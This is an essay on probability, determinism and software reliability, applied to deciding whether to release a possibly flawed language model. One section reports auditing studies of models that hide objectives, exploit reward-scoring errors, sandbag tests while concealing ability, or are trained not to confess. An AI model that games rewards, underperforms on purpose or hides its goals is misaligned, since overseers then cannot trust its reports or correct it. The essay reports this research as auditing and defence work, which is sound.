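Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues from what chance is supposed to do that the only possible chances in a deterministic world are 0 and 1. The unpredictable behaviour of a deterministic system would then not be chance. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, sets out three of Schaffer's arguments and replies to them.

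One argument against chance in a deterministic world is about belief. The philosopher David Lewis held that if you know the chance of an event, your degree of belief that it will happen should equal that chance, unless you have evidence that bears on the event other than through its chance. He thought that knowledge of the past and the laws of nature never counted as such evidence. But in a deterministic world, the past and the laws together imply whether a roulette wheel will stop on red. Anyone who knew them would have a degree of belief of 1 or 0, so the chance must also be 1 or 0.

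Another argument is that if red has some chance of coming up, it should be possible for red to come up given exactly the same past and laws. But determinism allows only one outcome. Schaffer also argues that chances have to follow from the laws of nature, and that deterministic laws never yield chances between 0 and 1.

Glynn replies that physics is not the only source of laws. In Mendel's genetics, if two pea plants each carry both versions of the genes for shape and colour, the probability that their offspring has round green peas is 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/16. Experiments confirm this law, and biologists use it to predict and explain, whether or not the particles underneath are deterministic. So the same offspring can have a 3/16 chance of round green peas at the level of genetics and a chance of 0 or 1 at the level of particles. Glynn sees no contradiction in this. Everyone already accepts that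 an event's chance can change over time, and he thinks it can also differ between levels of description.

Glynn follows the philosopher Carl Hoefer on the argument about belief. Someone who knows the complete past and the laws of physics knows the colour, but not through knowing its chance, and Lewis's principle makes an exception for that kind of evidence. According to Bradley's (2017) survey of the debate, *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?*, Hoefer thinks that chances consist of patterns in what happens. On that account, the wheel's steady half-and-half split between colours is the chance.

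Schaffer answers the point about genetics by appealing to Lewis's theory, on which the laws of nature are the statements that best combine simplicity with informativeness and fit to the facts. Schaffer says that the laws of physics plus the exact initial state of the universe would imply every detail of history, leaving nothing for a probabilistic law to add. Glynn objects that this information would still not show what to expect in general from a cross between two pea plants. The developer's case is similar. Her file of weights, together with the seed and the server's state, implies the answer to every prompt, but it doesn't show her that the model gets 2% of medical questions wrong, which is what she needs to know.

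The philosopher Dmitri Gallow defends a position in between. The method of arbitrary functions turns a spread of pushes into a probability of red, and he proposes taking the initial spread from the credences that a reasonable person would have. The resulting probability hardly depends on whose credences are used, since reasonable people with different opinions about the pushes all arrive at about one half. Gallow argues that such probabilities can explain long-run frequencies and that they guide belief in roughly the way Lewis wanted.

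This seems the most natural reading of the wheel, but for planning it hardly matters who is right, because Glynn and Schaffer give the same practical advice. Glynn finds it plausible that someone who knew all the physics and the exact state of the world should go by the probability of 0 or 1, and Schaffer can accept that someone who knows only the wheel should bet at even odds.

Bradley's survey also distinguishes philosophers who attach chances to single events from those who attach them only to repeatable kinds of set-up, and this distinction matters more to the developer. A biased coin would behave differently on the moon, so its chance of heads belongs to the whole set-up of coin, gravity and manner of tossing. On the strict frequency view, only repeatable set-ups have chances, so there is no such thing as the chance that her one model contains a hidden flaw. But she will run the model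 many times, so there may well be a chance that a run fails.

### An urn for software

Safety engineers have a standard argument that even a deterministic program can have a failure rate. A book chapter, *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, derives it. If a program is deterministic and a specification fixes the right output, each input either always succeeds or always fails. Each time the program runs, the engineer puts a ball into an urn. The ball is white if the output was right and black if it was wrong, and she writes a serial number on it in blue and the input in red. Balls with the same red number therefore always have the same colour.

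After a long time, the urn contains a complete record of how people have used the program. If someone then repeatedly draws a ball at random, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs, every draw has the same probability of being black, and no draw affects the next. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli process, and mathematicians have studied it for three centuries.

The share of black balls depends on how often each input occurs in use, which engineers call the operational profile. If w(d) is the share of runs with input d, the failure rate is

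$$p=\sum_{d\ \text{fails}} w(d)$$

Suppose a billing program receives only four requests: show a balance (70% of the time), take a payment (20%), give a refund (9%), and give a refund in foreign currency (1%). It always fails on the last one and never on the others, so its failure rate is 1%. At an airport where foreign-currency refunds make up 15% of requests, the same program would have a failure rate of 15%.

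Unlike Poincaré's wheel, which gives one half for almost any spread of pushes, the program has a failure rate that changes with every change in the profile. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, makes the same point about operating systems, whose reliability can differ greatly from one site to another. He writes that engineers talk loosely about a product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that they cannot measure it in one environment and calculate it for another.

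Within a single environment, the rate does allow predictions. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the probability that the first failure comes on run k:

$$\Pr(\text{first failure on run } k)=(1-p)^{k-1}p$$

The average wait is 1/p runs, or 100 runs at a rate of 1%. If the engineer knows that the rate is 1%, then after a hundred runs without a failure she should still expect to wait another hundred. (If she does not know the rate, the clean runs are evidence about it, and a later section covers how many she needs.)

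The randomness comes from drawing the balls, not from the program, and in real life nobody selects the requests at random. So the argument holds only if real use resembles drawing from the urn, and Ladkin and Littlewood list the conditions for that. They wrote for engineers who apply an international safety standard, and had heard that some of them calculate a program's reliability simply from the hours it has run without failing.

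Every run has to begin from the same state. Ladkin and Littlewood tell a story about Linux, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at startup so that the leftover data can seed its random-number generator. Someone apparently noticed this and cleared the memory, and the generator stopped working properly. Because the generator depends on data left over from earlier use, a new session of Linux is not a fresh start.

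The draws must also be independent, so that the result of one run gives no information about the next. Ladkin and Littlewood require the profile to stay identical, because a merely similar one can be badly misleading. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, triggered by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. That combination never appears in the records a customer sees. If it occasionally occurs in the customer's own use, the software will occasionally fail, even though the customer's profile otherwise matches the recorded one.

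Finally, somebody has to notice every failure. In the chapter on the urn, an imaginary blind person draws the balls and calls out "white" or "black" at random. Even if every ball is white, about half the reports will be "black", a steady frequency that has nothing to do with the urn.

### The panel at Brookhaven

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide in practice whether an argument of this kind was good enough when nuclear power plants in the United States were replacing analog control systems with digital ones. The NRC encourages probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts combine the probabilities of many separate failures to estimate the risk of an accident. Analysts knew how to do this for pumps and valves, but there was no agreed method for software, and it wasn't obvious that assigning a probability to software failure made sense.

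An advisory subcommittee recommended settling the principle first. In 2008 the NRC had Brookhaven National Laboratory bring together specialists in software reliability and risk assessment from around the world, to establish what it called a "philosophical basis" for including software failures in these calculations. The NRC's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013) reproduces the result. The panel stated that software failure is "basically a deterministic process", but that people know too little to account for everything that leads to a failure, and so describe it with probabilities. It also agreed on four points:

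1. Software fails.
2. It is possible to treat the occurrence of software failures probabilistically.
3. Failure rates and failure probabilities for software are meaningful.
4. Models of the reliability of digital systems can include them.

Some engineers deny the first point, though it sounds obvious, because they think a program only does what its code specifies. The next section discusses their objection.

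The panel's reason was incomplete knowledge, which is Laplace's reason and not Poincaré's. As the previous section showed, ignorance can justify a credence without showing that any frequency is stable. The third point needs a stable frequency, because a failure rate is only meaningful if failures actually occur at some rate, and the statement doesn't show that they do.

Later work partly closed the gap. Brookhaven chose the control system of a test reactor in Idaho as its example and planned to test the software on simulated accidents. It defined a separate operational profile for each type of accident, so that each type would get its own failure probability. According to the NRC document, the quality of this method is limited by how realistic the simulated profiles are. Brookhaven also tried a second method, in which experts judge how carefully a program was developed and use that to estimate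 the number of faults. An NRC subcommittee doubted this method because experts can be biased and it is hard to convert a number of faults into a failure rate.

### When the triggering input arrives

Bev Littlewood, a British specialist in software reliability, gives a better reason than the panel did. Engineers call failures caused by a design flaw systematic, because they recur whenever the same circumstances recur, and contrast them with the random failures of worn-out hardware. Littlewood finds this contrast very misleading, because "systematic" describes only how a flaw produces a failure once a triggering input has arrived. Nobody can say when such an input will arrive. People who depend on a program care about when it fails, and that can be as uncertain with a design flaw as with a worn part.

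The waiting times can be very long. Littlewood cites records of faults in large IBM systems. The most troublesome faults would each have shown up about once in 19 months of running, while around a third of all the faults would each have shown up about once in 5,000 years. All of them were definite mistakes in the code, with nothing random about them.

Littlewood's point changes the developer's decision. The example so far has assumed that she loses 100 if her model has a serious flaw. Suppose instead that she knows it has one, that the flaw causes a failure on one request in 100,000, and that she loses the 100 only if somebody triggers it before she replaces the model. If she expects 5,000 requests by then, the probability of at least one failure is about 4.9%, and release is worth +4.6. With 20,000 requests, the probability is about 18%, and release is worth −9.9. She is certain that the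 flaw exists, so the probability of a failure depends entirely on how many requests arrive and what they are.

In most cases she also won't know what triggers the flaw. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, point out that we can't foresee all the future inputs and don't know the program's faults. They add that anyone who knew which inputs would fail could use the information to fix the fault. Only the uncertainty about inputs has to do with frequencies. Not knowing the faults is ordinary ignorance about something already in the code, and the urn handles it only because it counts failures regardless of their cause.

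Jensen (2015) objects to this argument in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. Drawing on decades of work on military systems, he writes that software failures in combat tend to be irregular, dependent on each other and chaotic, and that treating them as random loses too much and can get people killed. He was replying to a message in which Littlewood restated the argument and called probability the only candidate for measuring such uncertainty. Jensen points to a literature on alternatives, some of which a later section discusses. The two disagree less about the urn itself, since Littlewood also writes that the simple models are "clearly not applicable to all systems", and a battlefield would fail to meet several of the conditions.

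### A single exchange with a language model

A chatbot that answers one question and then forgets it is fairly close to the sort of program the urn requires. Unless the service has a memory feature, every conversation starts from the same point. The seed, the batch size and the cache can still change the answer, but the urn model can absorb this. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* suggests following each possible result of a non-deterministic step separately and weighting it by how often it occurs. A prompt d then no longer simply succeeds or fails. It fails in some share q(d) of runs, and the overall rate is

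$$p=\sum_d w(d)\,q(d)$$

If "New York City" counted as a wrong answer, for example, the prompt about Feynman would have a q of 0.008 on that server. According to the chapter, the possible results soon become too many to list, but a developer who only wants to count failures doesn't need such a list.

Independence holds reasonably well between strangers. It breaks down when a news story sends thousands of people to ask about the same thing on the same day, or when one user rewords a refused request until it gets through. (People who choose their inputs on purpose are the subject of a later section.)

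The requirement of a constant profile is harder to meet. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss an operating system with about 100 million hours of logged use and no failure of the function in question. This record doesn't convince them, because the exact sequence of inputs from one session will almost certainly never occur again, and they can't see how anybody could show that future use will match the logged use. A language model could not meet that standard, since most long prompts are new.

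But the standard seems too strict. A pollster who interviews 1,000 voters only needs them to be a fair sample of those who will vote. Similarly, the developer needs her test prompts to come from the same source as the prompts her users will send, but no single prompt has to come up twice. She still has to guess, before release, what people will ask. Their habits will also change as they discover what the model is good for, so a rate measured in the first month may be wrong by the sixth.

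The condition that language models probably meet least well is that failures get noticed. A wrong answer can read just like a right one, whereas a crashed program is hard to miss. If reviewers catch four out of five failures and find a rate of 1%, the true rate is 1.25%, and a developer who knows what share they miss can correct for it. But if the reviewers make the same mistake as the model, they will record no failures.

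### An agent with a memory

An agent is a language model that works through a long task by itself, using tools and reading back its own earlier output. The first condition fails for an agent if each step counts as a run, because each step starts from the state that earlier steps produced.

Ladkin and Littlewood's remedy for software that returns to a fixed state from time to time is to count everything it receives between one reset and the next as a single input. Some protection systems in nuclear plants work like this, collecting readings for a short time, acting if they have to, and then starting again. A developer can treat an agent the same way if it begins each task with an empty memory and a clean set of files, provided that she counts tasks and not steps. A thousand tasks of fifty steps each give her 1,000 draws from the urn, not 50,000.

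The difference can be very large. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 2% of its steps. If the errors were independent, the share of fifty-step tasks with at least one error would be

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 64\%$$

Suppose instead that the agent sometimes writes a false assumption into its notes at the start of a task and then gets every step wrong, while it makes no errors in its other tasks. The error rate per step is still 2%, but now only 2% of tasks contain an error. This is Poincaré's exception for processes that preserve something of their starting state. The notes preserve the false assumption, just as a dealer who never changes the order of the cards preserves their starting order. Someone who knew only the error rate per step could not tell which of these agents she had.

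Even with resets, an agent partly creates its own inputs, because what it reads at step 30 depends on what it did at step 10. The developer can therefore sample only the tasks that people give it and the conditions in which it starts. If she updates the agent, its later steps will face a different mix of situations even when the tasks stay the same. Failures are also easier to miss. An agent might delete a file and restore it twenty steps later, so the final result looks fine. Ladkin and Littlewood insist on counting such masked failures, which requires someone to read the whole record of the task.

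Some agents keep their memory from one task to the next and are never reset, so an agent's entire period of use is one run. This is the same problem as Linux's leftover memory, or worse, because what the agent carries over shapes its decisions. If the developer has many such agents, each with its own memory, their separate runs could form a series, although copies of one model may well fail together, as a later section explains. With a single agent there is no series and so no frequency. A developer who wants a failure rate could wipe the memory after every task, but the agent would lose whatever it had learned.

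## The view that a design flaw should be found and removed, not given odds

The Brookhaven panel's first point was that software fails. Engineers who deny this accept that programs don't always work, but they say that a program with a mistake in it always does exactly what its code tells it to, so nothing about it ever breaks. On this view, the developer's model in the release example either has the flaw or doesn't, and she should find out which, and repair it if it does, instead of estimating p.

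### Why a flaw is not like wear

In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue that statistics works for mechanical parts because metal corrodes and fatigues, manufactured copies differ slightly, and engineers have long records of how often each part fails, and that none of this is true of code. Mechanical engineers still ask for a figure for the software so they can add up the risks of a whole system, and Daniels and Tudor remark that the answer "1 or 0" tends not to satisfy them. Tudor had already written in 2015, replying to Littlewood on a system safety mailing list, that a program "either works [in the context of use] or it doesn't".

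Daniels and Tudor accept the urn model's assumption that each run either succeeds or fails, but reject its other assumption, that the probability of success is the same on every run. They say the second assumption might hold for a simple safety interlock with no memory, but leads to overconfidence for most programs.

They also compare two programs with no known defects after 10,000 hours of use: one that never failed, and one that failed ten times and had each fault repaired. More failures should be expected from the second program in the next 10,000 hours. Faults also cluster. In one library of numerical software, about 80% of the components had no defects, so a component with one known defect probably has others. The urn model leaves out this clue because it includes only the number of failures, not their causes. The omission doesn't affect the count, but the clue would help someone trying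 to find the faults.

### Two standards

The rules for civil aircraft are largely consistent with the engineers' view. The standard DO-178C sorts software into levels by how dangerous its failure would be, and requires stricter development at the higher levels. But as Daniels and Tudor quote it, reaching a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software", so a safety analyst can't use the level in a risk calculation as they would use a pump's failure rate.

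IEC 61508 is a general safety standard for most other industries. It has engineers quantify the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, describes the standard as a break with the older aim of finding and fixing everything that could go dangerously wrong, which had come to seem endless and futile.

Software does not fit neatly into this scheme. The standard classes software failures as systematic, not random. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, notes that the standard's numerical targets apply to safety functions, which always involve some hardware, and not to software alone. Yet an annex explains how to evaluate existing software by counting its failure-free runs, and includes a table of how many each safety level requires. The annex describes this method as particularly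 appropriate for operating systems, but Ladkin thinks it is close to infeasible for them.

In the message Tudor was answering, Littlewood offers a less flattering explanation for the aviation rule. The most dangerous failures are required to occur no more than about once in a billion hours. He suspects that the industry could measure the reliability of its software but prefers not to, because it knows that any feasible measurement would fall far short of demonstrating that rate.

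### The counter

Suppose a program adds one to a counter each time it runs, and the counter has 16 bits, so it can hold numbers up to 65,535. The first 65,535 runs succeed. On the next run, the counter wraps round to zero and the program gives a wrong output. By the arithmetic of the IEC annex, the 65,535 clean runs would justify 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 21,000 fails, even though the next run is certain to fail.

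Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that nobody should have used the urn model here. The example breaks the condition that every run begins from the same state, so the runs are not independent, and the result of run 65,536 depends on how many runs came before. Programmers know this problem well and clear the memory before each run. If they do that here, the counter goes from zero to one every time and the fault never appears. If the program has to keep counting, the engineer must treat everything between two resets as a single run.

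This answers the example, but someone had to know about the counter to see that the condition was broken, because the record of clean runs could not have shown it. A language model's weights stay the same from run to run, so the obvious place to look for a hidden counter is the software around it. One candidate is an agent's notes, which grow with every step and eventually exceed the amount of text the model can take in.

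### The leap year

Clearing the memory does not help with the other example, because the trigger, the date, comes from outside the program. In that example, a program mishandles 29 February, and someone starts it on 1 March 2016. It runs without a failure for 1,460 days, or 35,040 hours, through the end of 28 February 2020, and fails the next day.

Ladkin doubts that anyone could have gained much confidence from those four years. The date is an input to the program, and the record covers only past dates when the ones that matter are in the future. The example therefore breaks the condition that future inputs come from the same operational profile as the recorded ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call this a textbook mistake in sampling. The tester should have drawn from all the dates on which people will use the program.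 This isn't hard, since ten years contain about 3,650 dates and a tester can set the clock to each one in turn. Ladkin mentions another usual remedy, which is to separate the date-dependent part of the program, check it by analysis, and use statistics only for the rest.

More hours of the same kind would not have helped. A hundred copies started on the same day would have logged 3.5 million hours without failure and then all failed together. Daniels and Tudor complain that statisticians treat a million copies running for an hour as equal to one copy running for a million hours. Ladkin answers that the two are equivalent, at least when the unit is an independent run. That is true of a program that meets the conditions. But Daniels and Tudor are right about the leap-year program, because a million hours that all fall on one afternoon in June are no evidence of how it will behave in February.

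The harder problem is knowing what the inputs are. Ladkin describes an experiment in which a team jammed satellite navigation signals in part of the North Sea and took a ship through. The radar was one of the systems that stopped working. Its manufacturer said it did not use GPS, but a small component from another supplier relied on GPS for timing. Ladkin concludes that developers of critical systems have to understand exactly what their software takes in. Every word of a language model's prompt, which often includes today's date, is an input, and nobody has a list of which words matter.

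### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the unit that measures the rocket's position and movement. Engineers had taken the unit's software almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

One routine in that software lined up the instruments before launch and kept running for a while after lift-off. This had allowed Ariane 4 crews to restart a countdown quickly after a hold. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the team kept it, apparently because they thought it unwise to change software that worked. The routine calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, which rises much faster on Ariane 5 than it did on Ariane 4. The value grew too large for the program to convert into a whole number,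 which caused an error. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and had protected four of them. They left this one unprotected because they believed it had a large safety margin.

Daniels and Tudor take the accident to show that even a small change in operational profile can be catastrophic. The change breaks the same condition as the leap year. In the urn model's terms, Ariane 4 flights hardly ever drew a ball with this input on it, and the first Ariane 5 flight drew one within 37 seconds. Ladkin and Littlewood would not have counted the Ariane 4 flights at all, because they require an identical distribution of inputs. But the accident could have been avoided without statistics, since according to the board, a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight signals would have exposed the fault.

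The backup unit's failure supports the engineers' case more strongly. The rocket carried two of these units, one running as a backup, and the specification required a unit that detected any error to shut down so that the other could take over. This rule suits hardware that breaks at random. If each unit breaks on one flight in 1,000, independently of the other, both break on one flight in a million. But the two units ran identical software, so the input that stopped one also stopped the other, and the rocket lost both although neither had a hardware fault. The board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme "of only addressing random hardware failures". It recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

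So the mistake was more specific than giving odds to a flaw. The designers had planned for errors as if each unit rolled its own die. (Programs by different teams are not independent either, as Knight and Leveson found in an experiment that a later section describes.)

### When a number ends the search

The American safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks likelihood estimates do harm even before anyone multiplies them. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), she criticises the grid on which many safety teams plot each danger by severity and likelihood. She thinks likelihood cannot be predicted with any accuracy, because new systems differ from old ones and people change how they use them. She also warns that a potentially catastrophic event with a low estimated frequency tends to be left off the grid and get less attention than it deserves.

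One of Leveson's examples is the Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessment rated a loss of flight information on the displays as catastrophic but improbable, because the helicopter had backup hardware and its software had been developed carefully. Neither protects much against a mistake in the requirements. Analysts using Leveson's method, STPA, start by listing the ways crew, software and equipment could together produce a dangerous state, rather than by estimating how likely a failure is. The list includes cases in which every part works as designed. They found realistic ways that every failure the official assessment had dismissed as improbable could happen. In another comparison, a naval vessel went into service on the basis of its official assessment and hit a nuclear submarine within two months, in what sounds like one of the STPA scenarios.

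Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from the inventor of the method. A long list of scenarios will also contain many that never happen. But she has a good explanation for such low numbers. Following the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, she notes that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of a cause. If no cause comes to mind, they call the event improbable, so an estimate may be low only because nobody has looked very hard for a cause.

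The worst case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 (Leveson, *Medical Devices*). One of the manufacturer's assessments put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10^−11, without justification. The manufacturer did not investigate when it heard of the first accident at a hospital in Yakima. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the manufacturer believed the machine could not have caused the patient's burn, partly because of a calculation that repairing a microswitch had made the machine 100,000 times safer.

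Failure rates can also prompt an investigation. Ladkin remembers computer operators in the 1970s and 1980s who knew by rule of thumb that every sixth or tenth restart would hang. When the share changed, they suspected a hardware problem and looked for it. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, the original target for the software that shuts down the reactor was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this target. The doubt led to an extensive safety review of the whole plant, which showed that one failure in 1,000 demands was acceptable because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Later tests supported the new figure with high confidence.

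Finding and removing flaws does not guarantee safety. The Therac-25's manufacturer repaired software flaws as they were found, but the machine stayed dangerous. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, conclude that "there will always be another bug". Repairs can also introduce new flaws. Ladkin describes a company whose sensors have had no failures caused by software in decades. IEC 61508 would nominally require the company to rewrite the software before using the sensors in a new safety-critical application, because the original developers could not have followed a standard that did not yet exist. The rewrite would replace a program that has an excellent record with one that has almost none.

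Daniels and Tudor prefer to rely on formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, and on the record of the aviation standard. In nearly 30 years, they write, no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed to that standard failed to meet its requirements. (Tudor's company sells a proof tool, and their paper reports a favourable trial of it.) Littlewood and Strigini answer that citing 30 years of safe flights is also a statistical argument, but one made without a statistical analysis. A proof is also only as good as the requirements it is checked against. Daniels and Tudor also say that in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes the software did what its requirements specified. Nobody has written requirements for a language model that are precise enough for such a proof.

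### What an investigation is worth

Decision theory offers a way to check whether giving odds discourages inquiry. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the person making it learns something first. With a 5% credence in a flaw, the developer would release her model now, for an expected value of +4.5. Suppose she could first order a perfect investigation. There is a 95% chance that it would clear the model, and she would release it and gain 10, and a 5% chance that it would find the flaw, and she would withhold the model and get 0. The expected value is then 9.5, so the information is worth 5.0. She should be willing to give up as much as half the gain from a sound release to get it.

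Real investigations make mistakes. Suppose hers catches 60% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models like hers, the results would be:

| | Sound | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 30 | 24% |
| No alarm | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |

After an alarm, the probability of a flaw is far above her threshold of 1/11, so she withholds. Without one, it is below the threshold and she releases. On average she gets

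$$\frac{855\times 10-20\times 100}{1000}=6.55$$

which is 2.05 more than she would get by releasing without a check. She should order the investigation if it costs less than that.

For the developer in the earlier comparison whose 5% is the chance of a physically random event, releasing is also worth +4.5, but an investigation would add nothing because there is nothing to find. The two developers should make the same choice today, but only the other one should pay for an investigation. The engineers are therefore right that "5%" on its own leaves out something important, namely how much of the uncertainty an investigation could resolve. A Bayesian can include that in the calculation.

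The value of a perfect investigation also depends on the credence itself:

| Credence in a flaw | Best choice now | Expected value now | Added by a perfect investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Release | 9.99 | 0.01 |
| 1% | Release | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| 5% | Release | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 1/11 | Either | 0 | 9.1 |
| 20% | Withhold | 0 | 8.0 |
| 50% | Withhold | 0 | 5.0 |

An investigation is worth most to a developer who is unsure whether there is a flaw, and almost nothing to one who is nearly sure there is none. Leveson's objection has force in the second case. If the evidence supports a 5% chance of a flaw but the developer writes down 0.01%, because she could think of no cause of failure, she will value a perfect investigation at 0.01 instead of 5.0. She will then skip the search that could have corrected her number. This seems to be what happened in the Therac-25 calculation.

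So far, finding the flaw has only let her withhold the model, but the engineers want to repair it. If a repair lowers her payoff by 2 and lets her release the model, a flawed model becomes worth 8 to her instead of 0. This raises the value of a perfect investigation from 5.0 to 5.4 if her credence that the model is flawed is 5%, and from 5.0 to 9.0 if it is 50%.

In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a Bayesian's decision. Write U(a) for the value of option a, and e for a possible result of the investigation. Then

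$$\max_a \sum_e \Pr(e)\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid e]\;\le\;\sum_e \Pr(e)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid e]$$

On the left, the planner chooses one option in advance and sticks to it whatever the result. On the right, she waits for the result and then chooses the best option. Waiting can't be worse on average, since she could still choose the option on the left. The two sides are equal when the same option is best after every result. This would happen if an investigation caught 60% of flaws but raised false alarms on half of all sound models. The probability of a flaw after an alarm would be only 5.9%, so she would release the model with or without an alarm.

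The theorem is about averages. With the 60% investigation, 95 of the 1,000 developers above would withhold a sound model because of a false alarm, and would have done better not to investigate. The theorem also assumes that getting the information takes no money, time or other resources, that investigating the system does not change its behaviour, and that the planner has a single credence, which she updates by Bayes' theorem. Planners who work with a range of probabilities sometimes refuse free information, as the next section explains. But for a Bayesian, having a number for p is never in itself a reason to stop investigating.

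### How much auditors can find inside a model

An engineer who finds the leap-year fault can point to the line of code that causes it, but a developer with a flawed language model has billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand. In practice, whether her 5% is more like a hidden fault or chance depends on how often investigators can find such flaws. Since 2025, researchers have tested this mostly by planting a flaw and asking others to find it.

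In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe a blind exercise of this kind. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit mistakes in the automatic scoring of its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams that found it had access to the weights and the training data. They used a mixture of searching the data, provoking the model with unusual prompts, and looking for recognisable concepts in its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read the replies, as a customer would, and did not find the goal.

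AI agents have done worse at investigating the same planted goal. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that a single agent identified the cause in 13% of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%. Agents built on newer models may well do better.

These rates give a rough idea of what an audit might be worth to the developer. If an audit catches a share c of flaws and never raises a false alarm, it adds 5c to the value of her decision. That is 0.65 at 13%, 2.1 at 42%, and 3.75 at three out of four. The last figure is based on four teams and one model, so it could easily be far off.

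The assumption of no false alarms is also generous, because auditors cannot raise a false alarm about a model that has a planted flaw. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), working with the UK's AI Security Institute, included honest models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests while hiding their real ability. The other team could not reliably tell these from the honest ones. A little extra training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding ability.

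How well an audit works also depends on how the flaw got there. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. Auditing agents had more success with models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it than with models that learned it from examples of the behaviour itself. The agents did worse still after the researchers trained the models not to confess. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agents much.

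Flaws that nobody planted are closer to what the developer fears, and researchers have had at least one clear success with them. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes behaved badly on unrelated topics. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause and found patterns of internal activity that resembled a "toxic persona". Strengthening the main pattern made a model behave badly, and weakening it reduced the bad behaviour. A few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good behaviour. This is very close to what the engineers ask for, but the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain.

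Explaining an arbitrary answer is harder. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the internal steps by which one of Anthropic's models reached its answers. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Suppose the developer orders an audit as good as the pooled agents', with a 42% chance of catching a flaw if there is one and no false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, her credence in a flaw falls from 5% to about 3% by Bayes' theorem.

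## The view that ignorance calls for a range of probabilities and more caution

That fall from 5% to 3% depends on the 5% the developer started with. If her credence in a flaw had been 20%, the same clean audit would have left it at about 13%, still too high for a release. Some economists and philosophers think that a person who cannot say which starting point is right should use a range of probabilities instead of pretending to have a single one, and should give more weight to the worse end of that range.

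### Knight's distinction

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. Roy and Zeckhauser, in *Ignorance*, add that he also sorted probabilities by how predictable they make things. Some are known in advance, as with a fair die. Others come from statistics, such as an insurer's records. The hardest are estimates, for which Knight saw "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances".

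A developer needs this sort of estimate when a new model might have a hidden flaw. She can look at earlier models, but she has to decide which are similar enough to count, and different choices give different rates.

A Bayesian would use a credence instead, though even Schwarz allows that this credence may be vague or indeterminate. The dispute is about whether that vagueness should change what people choose.

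### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that it often does, and that reasonable people see nothing wrong with this. (Daniel Ellsberg was a decision theorist and military analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers.) His best-known example is an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion nobody reveals. Someone draws one ball, and four bets are available:

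| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People choose between the first two bets and then between the last two. The most common choices are "red" and then "black or yellow". Each seems sensible because the number of winning balls is known. "Red" has exactly 30, while "black" could have anywhere from 0 to 60. "Black or yellow" has exactly 60, while "red or yellow" could have anywhere from 30 to 90.

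No single set of probabilities fits both answers. Call the probabilities of the three colours r, b and y. Someone who picks the bet with the better chance of winning and prefers "red" to "black" must think that r > b. If she also prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", then

$$b+y>r+y, \quad\text{so}\quad b>r$$

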